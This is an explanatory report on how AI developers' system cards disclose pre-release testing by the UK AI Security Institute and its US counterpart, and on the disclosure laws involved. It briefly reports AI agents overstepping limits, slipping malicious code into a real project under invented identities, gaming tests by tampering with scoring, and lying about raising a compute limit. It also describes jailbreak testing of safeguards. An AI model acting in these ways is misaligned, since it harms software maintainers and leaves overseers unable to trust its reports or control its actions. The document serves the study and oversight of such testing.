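# How frontier AI system cards acknowledge testing by government AI institutes

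## System cards and the government institutes that test AI models

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, which risks the company looked for, how it tested for them and what safeguards it added. The developer's staff write the card, and the company usually publishes it on or near the model's release date. Cards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can run past two hundred pages. Most of that covers the developer's own tests. A much smaller part covers outside testers, which since 2024 have included government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

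System cards have no standard format for acknowledging government testing. A few laws, including California's SB 53, now require large developers to disclose some information about outside evaluators, but developers still choose the wording and largely decide which results to publish.

Developers also use different names for these documents. "Model card" is the older term. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed it in 2019 for a short sheet on a single trained model, covering its intended uses, measured performance and known limits. A system card, strictly speaking, also covers the filters, usage rules and product around the model, but companies do not keep to this distinction. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards. Google DeepMind publishes a shorter model card and, for its strongest models, a separate safety framework report. The framework is a company policy that defines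 which levels of capability count as dangerous, and in the report the company states whether the new model has reached any of them. An addendum is a supplement to an earlier card. A developer may issue one for a variant or new feature instead of writing a full card, as Anthropic did in June 2024 when it documented Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an addendum to its Claude 3 card. A mention of government testing can therefore appear in any of these documents, even if the main card has none.

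### The institutes

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, out of a taskforce that had begun work that summer. In the institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, its chair recalled arriving in June 2023 to find only one AI researcher in its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

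The institute's access to models goes back to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, held in the month it was founded, where 11 countries and the leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The agreement was political and had no statutory basis. Under it, the institute had tested one frontier model before its release ("pre-deployment testing") by spring 2024. Two years later, the arrangement was still voluntary but had become routine for three companies. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in evidence to Parliament in July 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all been giving the institute access to their latest main models before release.

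On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put the emphasis on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In July 2026 it moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the central ministry that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move along with the break-up of the science department. Its *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that in September the government also made Leung security adviser to its new AI Taskforce, which drives national AI strategy. The testers are now much closer to political decisions than they were in 2024.

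The American counterpart has had three names in under three years. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. When NIST announced the institute's leadership, it said the institute's purpose included supporting the duties that Biden's executive order on AI had given to Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in mid-2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI in general. Cards from before autumn 2026 carry the older names.

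The centre's remit is narrower than its original name suggested. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence. It can download foreign models with public weights, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

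OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with the US institute in August 2024, and later that year the institute tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The American centre has been less stable than the British institute. An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the administration hired and dismissed one director within days. The next, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials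 to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had already been asked to report there informally. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the closer tie could bring the centre prominence and money.

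The centre has also published less, which makes it harder to check a card against the tester's own account. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. NIST does list a draft guide from the centre on measuring how far AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027, but the guide covers method and doesn't assess any particular company's model.

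Several other governments test models on a smaller scale. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the European Commission have taken part in joint testing exercises with the British institute through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### What the institutes test

Government testers examine three things. A system card that mentions "testing" without specifying which of them it covered omits most of what a reader would want to know.

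One thing the institutes test is dangerous capability, meaning whether the model could help somebody do serious harm or do it unaided. Cyber testers often use a "capture the flag" challenge. They hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a target computer system, connect the model to software that lets it run commands and recover from errors, and see whether it can break in and find the flag. Scoring is automatic because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. For chemistry and biology, the institutes can run an uplift study, which compares how well volunteers do on a harmless stand-in task when some have the model's help and others use ordinary internet search.

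A model that refuses to take part will score badly on such a test however much it knows. Testers therefore look for ways around the refusals or ask the developer for a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Even then, a low score is weak evidence of safety. The AI Security Institute conceded in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a determined attacker might. It had also found that performance differed greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area reveals little about the others.

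Testers separately assess the strength of a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, classifiers that block dangerous content, and account closures for abusers. In these tests, they leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. A tester might take a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and try to get the answer through role-play, disguised wording or a long series of innocent-looking questions. A prompt that works is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests, which makes it much more serious because an attacker needs to find it only once. When the British institute tested publicly available models in April 2024, even basic jailbreaks worked. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, for example if it has little dangerous knowledge but weak safeguards, or a lot of dangerous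 knowledge but strong safeguards.

Finally, testers examine the model's alignment, meaning whether it stays within what its users and developers intend when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, a tester might ask an AI agent to review some code, leave it an easy chance to sabotage the work, and watch what it does.

Capability tests can also produce evidence about a model's behaviour by accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWEEK, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute identified no real harm. The institute had given the agents internet access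 and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the figures do not apply to ordinary use.

The institutes have not given these subjects equal weight. The British institute's early list of priorities covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards, but did not list alignment separately. The American centre's official remit mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although its researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

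Tests also differ in depth. *Early lessons* describes three tiers that the AI Security Institute was still piloting, and the words "UK AISI tested the model" could refer to any of them. The lightest tier consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If those raise concern, a standard round adds manual work and some expert attacks over another week or two. The most intensive tier includes full expert red-teaming (attacks by specialists playing the adversary) and sometimes uplift studies, and can take several weeks. Developers' release schedules put pressure on testing at every tier.

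### No power to approve a release

Neither institute licenses AI models or has a general power to block a release. Companies make their own deployment decisions, and a mention in a system card does not certify the model. UK AISI disclaimed that role in *Early lessons*, where it judged the science too new for outside evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. It offered a check on companies' claims, feedback they could use to improve their safeguards, and better information for government. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) similarly says the institute's findings help companies strengthen safeguards and make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

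In mid-2026, the US Commerce Department did impose export controls on new Anthropic models over their offensive cyber capabilities, then lifted them about two weeks later, according to Mitchell in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A favourable test may well have helped, but the legal power was Commerce's authority over exports, and the public heard the testers' opinion in Anthropic's words. The dispute also involved officials other than the testers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, as the point of contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic.

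The US government has since added testing procedures but no licensing requirement. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that the administration did not publish the framework when it completed it. Outsiders therefore could not see what participating developers had agreed to. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a further voluntary pact. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to the ABC News story.

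In Britain, Narayan defended the voluntary system in the summer of 2026 but declined to rule out legislation. Any such law would have to specify whether testers examine only the underlying model or the full agent, including its tools, passwords and network access. The government had still not announced a legal duty when the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) set out the government's plans on 30 November. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

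## How a government test result reaches a system card

Several people handle a government tester's finding before it appears in a system card, and most of them work for the developer. Company staff decide what the tester can examine, whether the finding affects the release, and whether and how the card describes it. Much of the public evidence about this process comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety and sends them questionnaires about outside testing. The companies' answers are self-reported and mostly don't separate government institutes from private testing firms.

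### Access and testing

The process starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, dates the company's agreement with the British institute to August 2024, the same month as its agreement with the American one. Access comes with confidentiality terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in answers about its o3 model, that findings from the pre-release period fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval before a tester can publish them. Testers who accept such terms give up some control, before testing begins, over what the public will learn.

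What a result means also depends on the kind of access testers had. A developer can give them the ordinary interface with its filters running, that interface with the filters off, or a helpful-only model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI used all three with outside testers of GPT-5, while Google DeepMind went no further than switching off the filters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its testers still faced any refusals trained into the model. A reader can't interpret a low score unless the card states the kind of access. The survey lists the kinds OpenAI gave but doesn't match them to particular testers, so it doesn't show what access the government institutes had.

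Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. OpenAI gave the outside testers of o3 early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as candidates for the final launch. The American institute tested these versions for cyber and biological capabilities. The British institute tested cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, along with an early version of the safeguards. A jailbreak that worked against the early safeguards may have failed against the released ones, and later training may have introduced weaknesses that the testers could not have found. Anthropic likewise gave the British institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version of Grok 4 that outsiders had examined in the final round of testing, which removes this doubt, although it did not name the outsiders.

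Testing time is also short, so a team that reports finding nothing may not have had time to finish. No outside tester of GPT-5 had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. At least one tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro had between three and five weeks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of serious risks. That period includes designing and debugging the tests, some of which a tester can do before access begins, so the comparison is a little unfair to the companies. But the companies' figures are maximums, and the institutes may have had less time than the tester with the longest access.

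### What the developer does with the findings

Test findings normally reach the developer long before the public, and some may never be written up as a report. The UK government has described UK AISI's results as feeding into "day-to-day engagement" with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. If a tester reports a weakness on a call and the company's engineers fix it that week, the system card's author may have no document to cite.

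The institutes withhold some information too. Early on, the British AI Safety Institute said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests. It aimed to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The company is therefore not always responsible when a system card gives little detail about a test. But a company can usually disclose a result without revealing the method. It can report that testers found a universal jailbreak without printing the jailbreak, or that a model gave dangerous laboratory advice without repeating the advice.

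Anthropic's staff check outside findings before using them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testers sent summaries of their initial findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final model. These checks can catch mistakes and show whether a problem in an early snapshot survived into the released version. But once Anthropic has repeated a test, its system card can present Anthropic's version of the result, and readers may not see the tester's original. Anthropic says it stores none of the content from external evaluations, so its staff depend on what the testers send them.

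The company then decides on the release. OpenAI told the OECD that outside testers' results inform its review of each model. It said in general terms that model developers, product teams and risk reviewers go over test results and set priorities based on impact, feasibility and the company's risk thresholds. Because feasibility is one of the criteria, a finding can be correct and important and still lead to no change before launch.

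A finding also has to arrive in time. Outside testers of GPT-5 finished their work after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, so their results could have affected the public launch but not the internal deployment decision. xAI reported that all outside tests of Grok 4 were complete before broad internal use. A result that arrives in the last few days before release may be too late to affect the decision or appear in the card. The card might then mention the testing without giving the finding.

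### Who approves the wording

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes excerpts agreed with the tester, and that it has "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Sometimes its staff write their own summary of the tester's findings and send it to the tester before release. By the time of GPT-5, the company said it sent these summaries to confirm that they were factually accurate.

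A fact check lets the tester correct errors but not insist that a finding be included, and OpenAI mentioned no such right. If an institute found two weaknesses and the company fixed one, a sentence about only the fixed one would pass the check, and readers would never learn of the other. OpenAI's answers also don't distinguish the institutes from private testing firms, so it is unclear whether UK AISI or CAISI has negotiated stronger terms, or whether officials in their parent departments read a passage before it is published.

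Google DeepMind's outside testers were even less involved in writing the published text. They chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data. Google's experts then reviewed the model's outputs, rated how severe the harm was under the company's framework, and wrote the reports. The published judgement was therefore Google's, though the testers may well have agreed with it.

A tester who thinks a passage misleading can try to publish a separate account. Whether that is possible depends on the terms of access, which the Future of Life Institute compared for several models from 2025:

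| Developer and model | Government testers identified | Longest access for any outside tester | Testers' freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Not given | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | CAISI and UK AISI | Two to three weeks | Free for separate tests of the released model; pre-release findings need approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Not given |
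| xAI, Grok 4 | None | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Not given | Free after release |

The Chinese academy in the last row answers to China's industry ministry, so the use of state-linked testers extends beyond Britain and America. The survey found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

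Under OpenAI's terms, a government institute needs the company's approval to publish its findings from pre-release testing, which would show what OpenAI could have known when it launched the model. The institute can test the released model again and publish those results without approval, but the new test may be of a different version, and it comes after the decision that the first test was supposed to inform.

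The institutes have sometimes left it to the companies to describe their work together. When the AI Security Institute wrote about its experts' work with developers to find and fix weaknesses in safeguards, it referred readers to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI on how the collaboration works.

### What developers say they will report

OpenAI's stated policy on reporting outside findings is loose. In April 2025 it told the OECD that it reports them in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and it later used the same words to the Future of Life Institute. Both times it had just named the American and British institutes among its testers. But the examples it gave the OECD came from private organisations. Apollo Research had tested the o1 model for scheming, and METR had tested the model's ability to work autonomously.

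OpenAI did not define "possible" or "relevant" in those answers. "Possible" presumably allows for confidentiality agreements, security-sensitive details and testers who would rather not be mentioned. The company judges what is "relevant". So when a card names an institute but reports none of its findings, the policy fits several explanations equally well: the institute may have found nothing of interest, asked the company not to publish its findings, or found something that the company preferred to leave out.

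In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that independent assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects, and gave more detail on the confidentiality and publication terms it sets. Outside testers may well stop OpenAI's staff from fooling themselves, since the staff see the full findings, but the public sees only what the same staff select for the card. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as "additional evidence for claims" about a model's capabilities and safety measures. Someone drafting a card with that purpose in mind can easily fit in a finding that supports the company's claims, but will find it harder to include one that undermines a claim, even though that finding is at least as useful to readers.

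Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to less. Google writes that it "may engage" outside parties, including governments, where appropriate, so even the testing is optional. The disclosure section mainly covers information Google would send to governments. If a model reaches one of Google's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant details with the appropriate authorities, possibly including evaluation results and its plans for reducing the risk. Google does not promise in that section to publish what government testers report to it.

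### Duties to disclose

Four texts are relevant to what developers must disclose about outside testing: the Seoul commitments of 2024, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. None requires a company to publicly name a government tester.

The oldest of these documents is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies initially signed the voluntary commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google. Critics later accused Google of breaching them. The companies agreed that their risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their home governments. A company's home government is defined as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the United States, so the commitments cover UK AISI's evaluations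 only if the US government considers it a suitable body or if it counts as an independent evaluator.

The signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company could keep the promise by explaining that governments take no part. The text doesn't require an explanation for each release, so a general paragraph in a policy document would arguably be enough. The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They agreed to share more detailed information privately with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

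The American laws are binding and more specific. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines by the computing power used in training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, and how far "third-party evaluators were involved". They can put all this in a system card. The law does not define "third-party evaluators", mention government institutes in that clause, or require developers to name the evaluators. A sentence disclosing that outside organisations had tested the model for cyber and biological risks would arguably satisfy the clause.

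The duty to give results covers only assessments that the developer conducts under its own published safety framework. If UK AISI tests a model under a separate voluntary agreement, and the developer does not treat the test as part of its framework, the developer could argue that the law does not require it to report the result.

This also weakens the rule on redactions. A developer can redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the rule covers only material that would otherwise be in the report, so a developer can leave out a government finding without explanation if the law never required it.

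California law forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Under that rule, a company would find it hard to defend a card that presented an institute's alarming result as reassuring. Leaving the result out could also count as misleading, presumably depending on what else the company wrote in the card.

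The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies California's clause on third-party evaluators and its permission to use a system card, and has almost the same wording on redactions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. In New York, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whether they fail to publish a report or make a false statement. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect, so it does not apply to the cards developers published from 2024 to 2026, and California's law applies only to those from 2026.

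The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring developers to disclose whether testers had any influence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories commit to much more than the Seoul signatories did. They must use qualified, independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or an early search found nobody suitable. They must give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. Before putting a model on the market, they must also write a report that explains, among other things, how they decided to go ahead and "whether and how" the outside evaluators' input informed the decision.

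The report must also describe the access that evaluators had, unless the developer arranges for them to tell the regulator directly. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator and attach or link to any reports the evaluators produced, as far as confidentiality permits. The evaluators control the publication of their own findings. Together, these rules would give readers of a system card most of the information they want.

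The full report, however, goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level, but it need not include the evaluators' names, their findings or their effect on the decision. Government institutes seem to fit the Code's definition of an independent evaluator, which is based on freedom from the developer's money and control, but the Code does not require developers to choose them.

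After release, a signatory must revise its report when something seriously undermines its case that the model is safe enough, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Each revision must include a changelog of what changed and why. California requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. If an institute finds a serious weakness a month after launch, the public may therefore learn of it from a revised card, an addendum or the next model's card, or not at all. Anyone who quotes a card should note its date or version, because developers revise them.

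### Six questions for reading a passage

Since the rules leave so much to the developer, readers need some way of checking how much a passage tells them. These six questions apply to any of them:

1. Who ran the test? An institute's name lets a reader look for the institute's own account. "Government partners" or "external experts" does not.
2. Which version of the model did the testers have, and with what access? An early checkpoint may differ from the released model, and a model that refuses to answer may hide what it knows.
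3. What were they testing: dangerous capabilities, safeguards or alignment?
4. What did they find? A result can be a number, a comparison or a description of a failure, as long as it is specific.
5. What limits the finding? A short testing window, too few attempts or an unfinished analysis can all make a model look safer than it is.
6. What did the developer change because of it? The answer might be a new filter, more training, a delay or a narrower release.

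A bare acknowledgement names an institute but reports none of its results. An attributed finding is a specific result that the card credits to a named tester, and a stated consequence is a change that the developer says it made in response. The six questions measure how much a card discloses rather than the quality of the testing. A card may disclose less about three weeks of expert attacks on the model than about an afternoon's work.

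A system card might include a sentence like this invented one: "Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model for cyber risks, and its findings were consistent with our own."

The acknowledgement makes clear who did the testing, so the reader can look for a report from UK AISI. Its description of the model as "an early version" is honest, but it leaves out how much the model changed afterwards and whether the testers had a helpful-only model or the ordinary one with its refusals.

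"Cyber risks" is just as vague about what was tested. The testers may have measured how well the model could break into a computer network, or they may have tried to get it to help with hacking despite its safeguards. Only the first test measures hacking ability, since a model that refused to help may have been very good at hacking.

The phrase "consistent with our own" gives no specific result, so readers need to find the company's cyber results elsewhere in the card to interpret it. If the company had rated the model as highly dangerous, the institute's agreement would be bad news, despite the reassuring wording. The company also made the comparison itself, and it could call the two sets of findings consistent even if the institute had found one serious problem that the company's staff had missed. The sentence is therefore closer to a bare acknowledgement than to an attributed finding.

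The sentence doesn't state the limits of the testing or what resulted from it. It would be true whether the institute found nothing that needed fixing, found a weakness that the company repaired or accepted, or delivered its full results after the launch.

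## Acknowledgements that name the institutes and report no findings

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it disclosed that the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had tested the model before release. In the trade press, MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called this "a rare move". Anthropic mentions the testing in two sentences of its eight-page *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. In one, it gives UK AISI as an example of the outside partners that assessed the model. In the other, it writes that the institute tested "a near-final model" and shared the results with the US institute under a memorandum of understanding.

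UK AISI ran the tests, and the American institute only received the results. "Near-final" roughly identifies the version tested, but Anthropic did not describe the access UK AISI had. This omission matters because Anthropic warned in the same addendum that a model's refusals can make capability tests underestimate it. Anthropic's own staff used "internal research techniques" to get answers that the model would normally have refused to give, but Anthropic did not say whether UK AISI could use them too.

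It is also unclear what the institute tested. Anthropic's staff had looked at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, hacking and autonomy. The sentence about the institute comes straight after this and begins "The UK AISI also", so a reader would naturally assume that the institute covered the same areas, but Anthropic didn't say that it did.

Anthropic also gave no finding, limit or consequence. It classified the model at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the grade in its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that it judges to pose no catastrophic risk, "based on our assessments". It mentioned the outside testers after that, introducing them with the word "Additionally". If the model had crossed one of the company's preset thresholds, a council of staff and outside experts would have met to consider more testing or stronger protection. Anthropic did not specify whether a worrying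 result from UK AISI would have led to the same meeting.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described both in a second addendum, the *Model Card Addendum*. It wrote that, as part of its "continued effort to partner with external experts", the American and British institutes had carried out "joint pre-deployment testing" of the new Sonnet. The sentence appears in both the introduction and the section on catastrophic risks, with no added detail in the latter. The US institute was now a tester, but Anthropic otherwise disclosed less than in June, because it no longer described the version tested. Readers could also easily miss that the sentence applies only to the new Sonnet and not to Haiku.

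A short acknowledgement like this can refer to a lot of work. Four weeks after the release, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report of more than 45 pages on the same tests. Each institute had run its own tests, and together they covered four areas, including the strength of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's sentence gave no indication that safeguards had been tested. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, so it had something to summarise, though it may not have had much time to do so.

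### OpenAI from o1 to o4-mini

In its system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, OpenAI (2024) mentioned the institutes in a single sentence. The card is dated 5 December 2024. The sentence begins "Additionally, as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts", which is almost the same wording Anthropic had used six weeks earlier. OpenAI then wrote that the two institutes had run "a set of pre-deployment evaluations" on "a version of the o1 model", and that these were "not included in this report".

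"A version" could mean an early checkpoint or a model very close to the released one. OpenAI warned in the next paragraph that the model's performance in public use might differ slightly from the card's figures, but it did not connect this warning to the institutes' tests. "A set of" evaluations could include any number of tests on any subject.

"Not included in this report" is the most useful part of the sentence. Anthropic's addenda only mention the institutes, whereas OpenAI told readers that there was more to know and that the card left it out. OpenAI did not explain why. The institutes may have wanted to publish the results themselves, as they later did, OpenAI may not have had permission to include them, or they may have come too late. These are all ordinary reasons, and OpenAI could have said which one applied in a few more words.

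OpenAI also got the British tester's name wrong, writing "the UK Safety Institute" without "AI", although the abbreviation in brackets is correct. An official who checked the sentence for accuracy, as OpenAI later said testers do with its summaries, would probably have corrected the institute's own name. Perhaps nobody at the institute saw the sentence, or perhaps OpenAI didn't think a sentence without findings needed checking.

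In the same part of the card, OpenAI gave precise figures from its own work, such as the 0.17% of about 100,000 responses that an automated monitor had flagged as deceptive.

The next card in the series, for o3-mini, came out on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) named neither institute in its account of the testing or in its acknowledgements, which list Gray Swan AI as the only red-teaming organisation. It is unclear from the card whether the institutes tested the model. They may have skipped it because it was smaller and faster, but it was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Medium" risk level for autonomy, which might have interested them. The card also states that taking part in the testing "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI", a disclaimer that would have been useful next to any mention of a government tester.

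In April 2025 OpenAI described government testing of o3 and o4-mini in much more detail. (The online card is dated 1 March 2024, which must be wrong, because it uses the name UK AI Security Institute, which the British government adopted in February 2025.) OpenAI listed the subjects that each institute had tested, and disclosed that the institutes had early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. The card therefore shows who ran the tests and what they were testing, and gives some information about version and access, but it includes no results.

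The missing results stand out because OpenAI reported findings from three private testers on the pages that follow:

- METR worked on the models for 15 days and found o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one set of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring five times.
- Apollo Research described an agent that had 100 computing credits and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then lied about it when questioned.
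- Pattern Labs, a security company, reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

Both institutes had also tested hacking ability, but of the three outside cyber assessments, the public got only the private company's results. After reviewing OpenAI's own evaluations, its internal Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached the "High" level in any risk category, but readers can't tell whether the institutes would have agreed.

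The danger of revealing hacking methods doesn't fully explain the omission of findings, since Pattern Labs' scores don't reveal any methods. A government institute may have stricter publication rules than a private company, but OpenAI mentioned no such rules.

### Anthropic's passages side by side

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic replaced its usual sentence with a stronger claim. It wrote that both institutes had tested the model under "voluntary Memorandums of Understanding", across the areas covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said the testing had improved its understanding of capabilities relevant to national security, and that it had used the institutes' analysis "to inform our ASL determination". It also said it had given the institutes and METR its own report on the model's capabilities and asked for feedback.

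Of these passages, only this one ties the institutes' testing directly to Anthropic's decision about a model's safety level. But "inform" is a weak word, and could mean that the institutes confirmed what the staff already thought, changed their minds on a close call, or gave them a few pages of background reading. Anthropic released the model under ASL-2, the same level as its predecessor. The passage doesn't give a finding or state a consequence, so readers can't tell whether the testing made any difference to that outcome.

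Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025. Its section on third-party assessments repeats the October 2024 sentence, changing only the model's name and the British institute's name, which was new. It adds that the institutes had made "independent assessments" of CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks, and that they would receive a "minimally redacted" copy of the company's capabilities report. The passage omits the claim that their analysis had informed the safety level.

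| Model and date | Operative words | Version tested | Subjects tested | Effect claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK AISI "also conducted pre-deployment testing" | "near-final" | Not given | None |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | "continued effort to partner with external experts"; "joint pre-deployment testing" | Not given | Not given | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | "voluntary Memorandums of Understanding" | Not given | Areas in Anthropic's scaling policy | Helped to "inform our ASL determination" |
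| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Same as October 2024 | Not given | CBRN, cyber and autonomy | "more thorough understanding of potential risks" |

The missing claim matters more for Opus 4 than it would have for earlier models, because Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter standard than any earlier Claude model had needed. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require ASL-3 but could not rule it out, so an institute's view would have been useful. Anthropic did list "third-party assessments" among its sources of evidence in its general description of the decision, so the institutes may have played a part. It didn't say which assessments it used or what they contributed.

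One finding in the card could have come from an institute. Anthropic wrote that several of its "external red-teaming partners" had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. It did not name the partners, which may have been private firms, so readers have no grounds for attributing the finding to either government.

As with the two models of October 2024, the institutes tested only one of the pair. A summary that mentions only "Claude 4" could lead readers to assume that Sonnet 4 went through the same government testing, which Anthropic does not say. Anthropic revised the card in July and September 2025, but none of the changes it listed altered the passage on the institutes.

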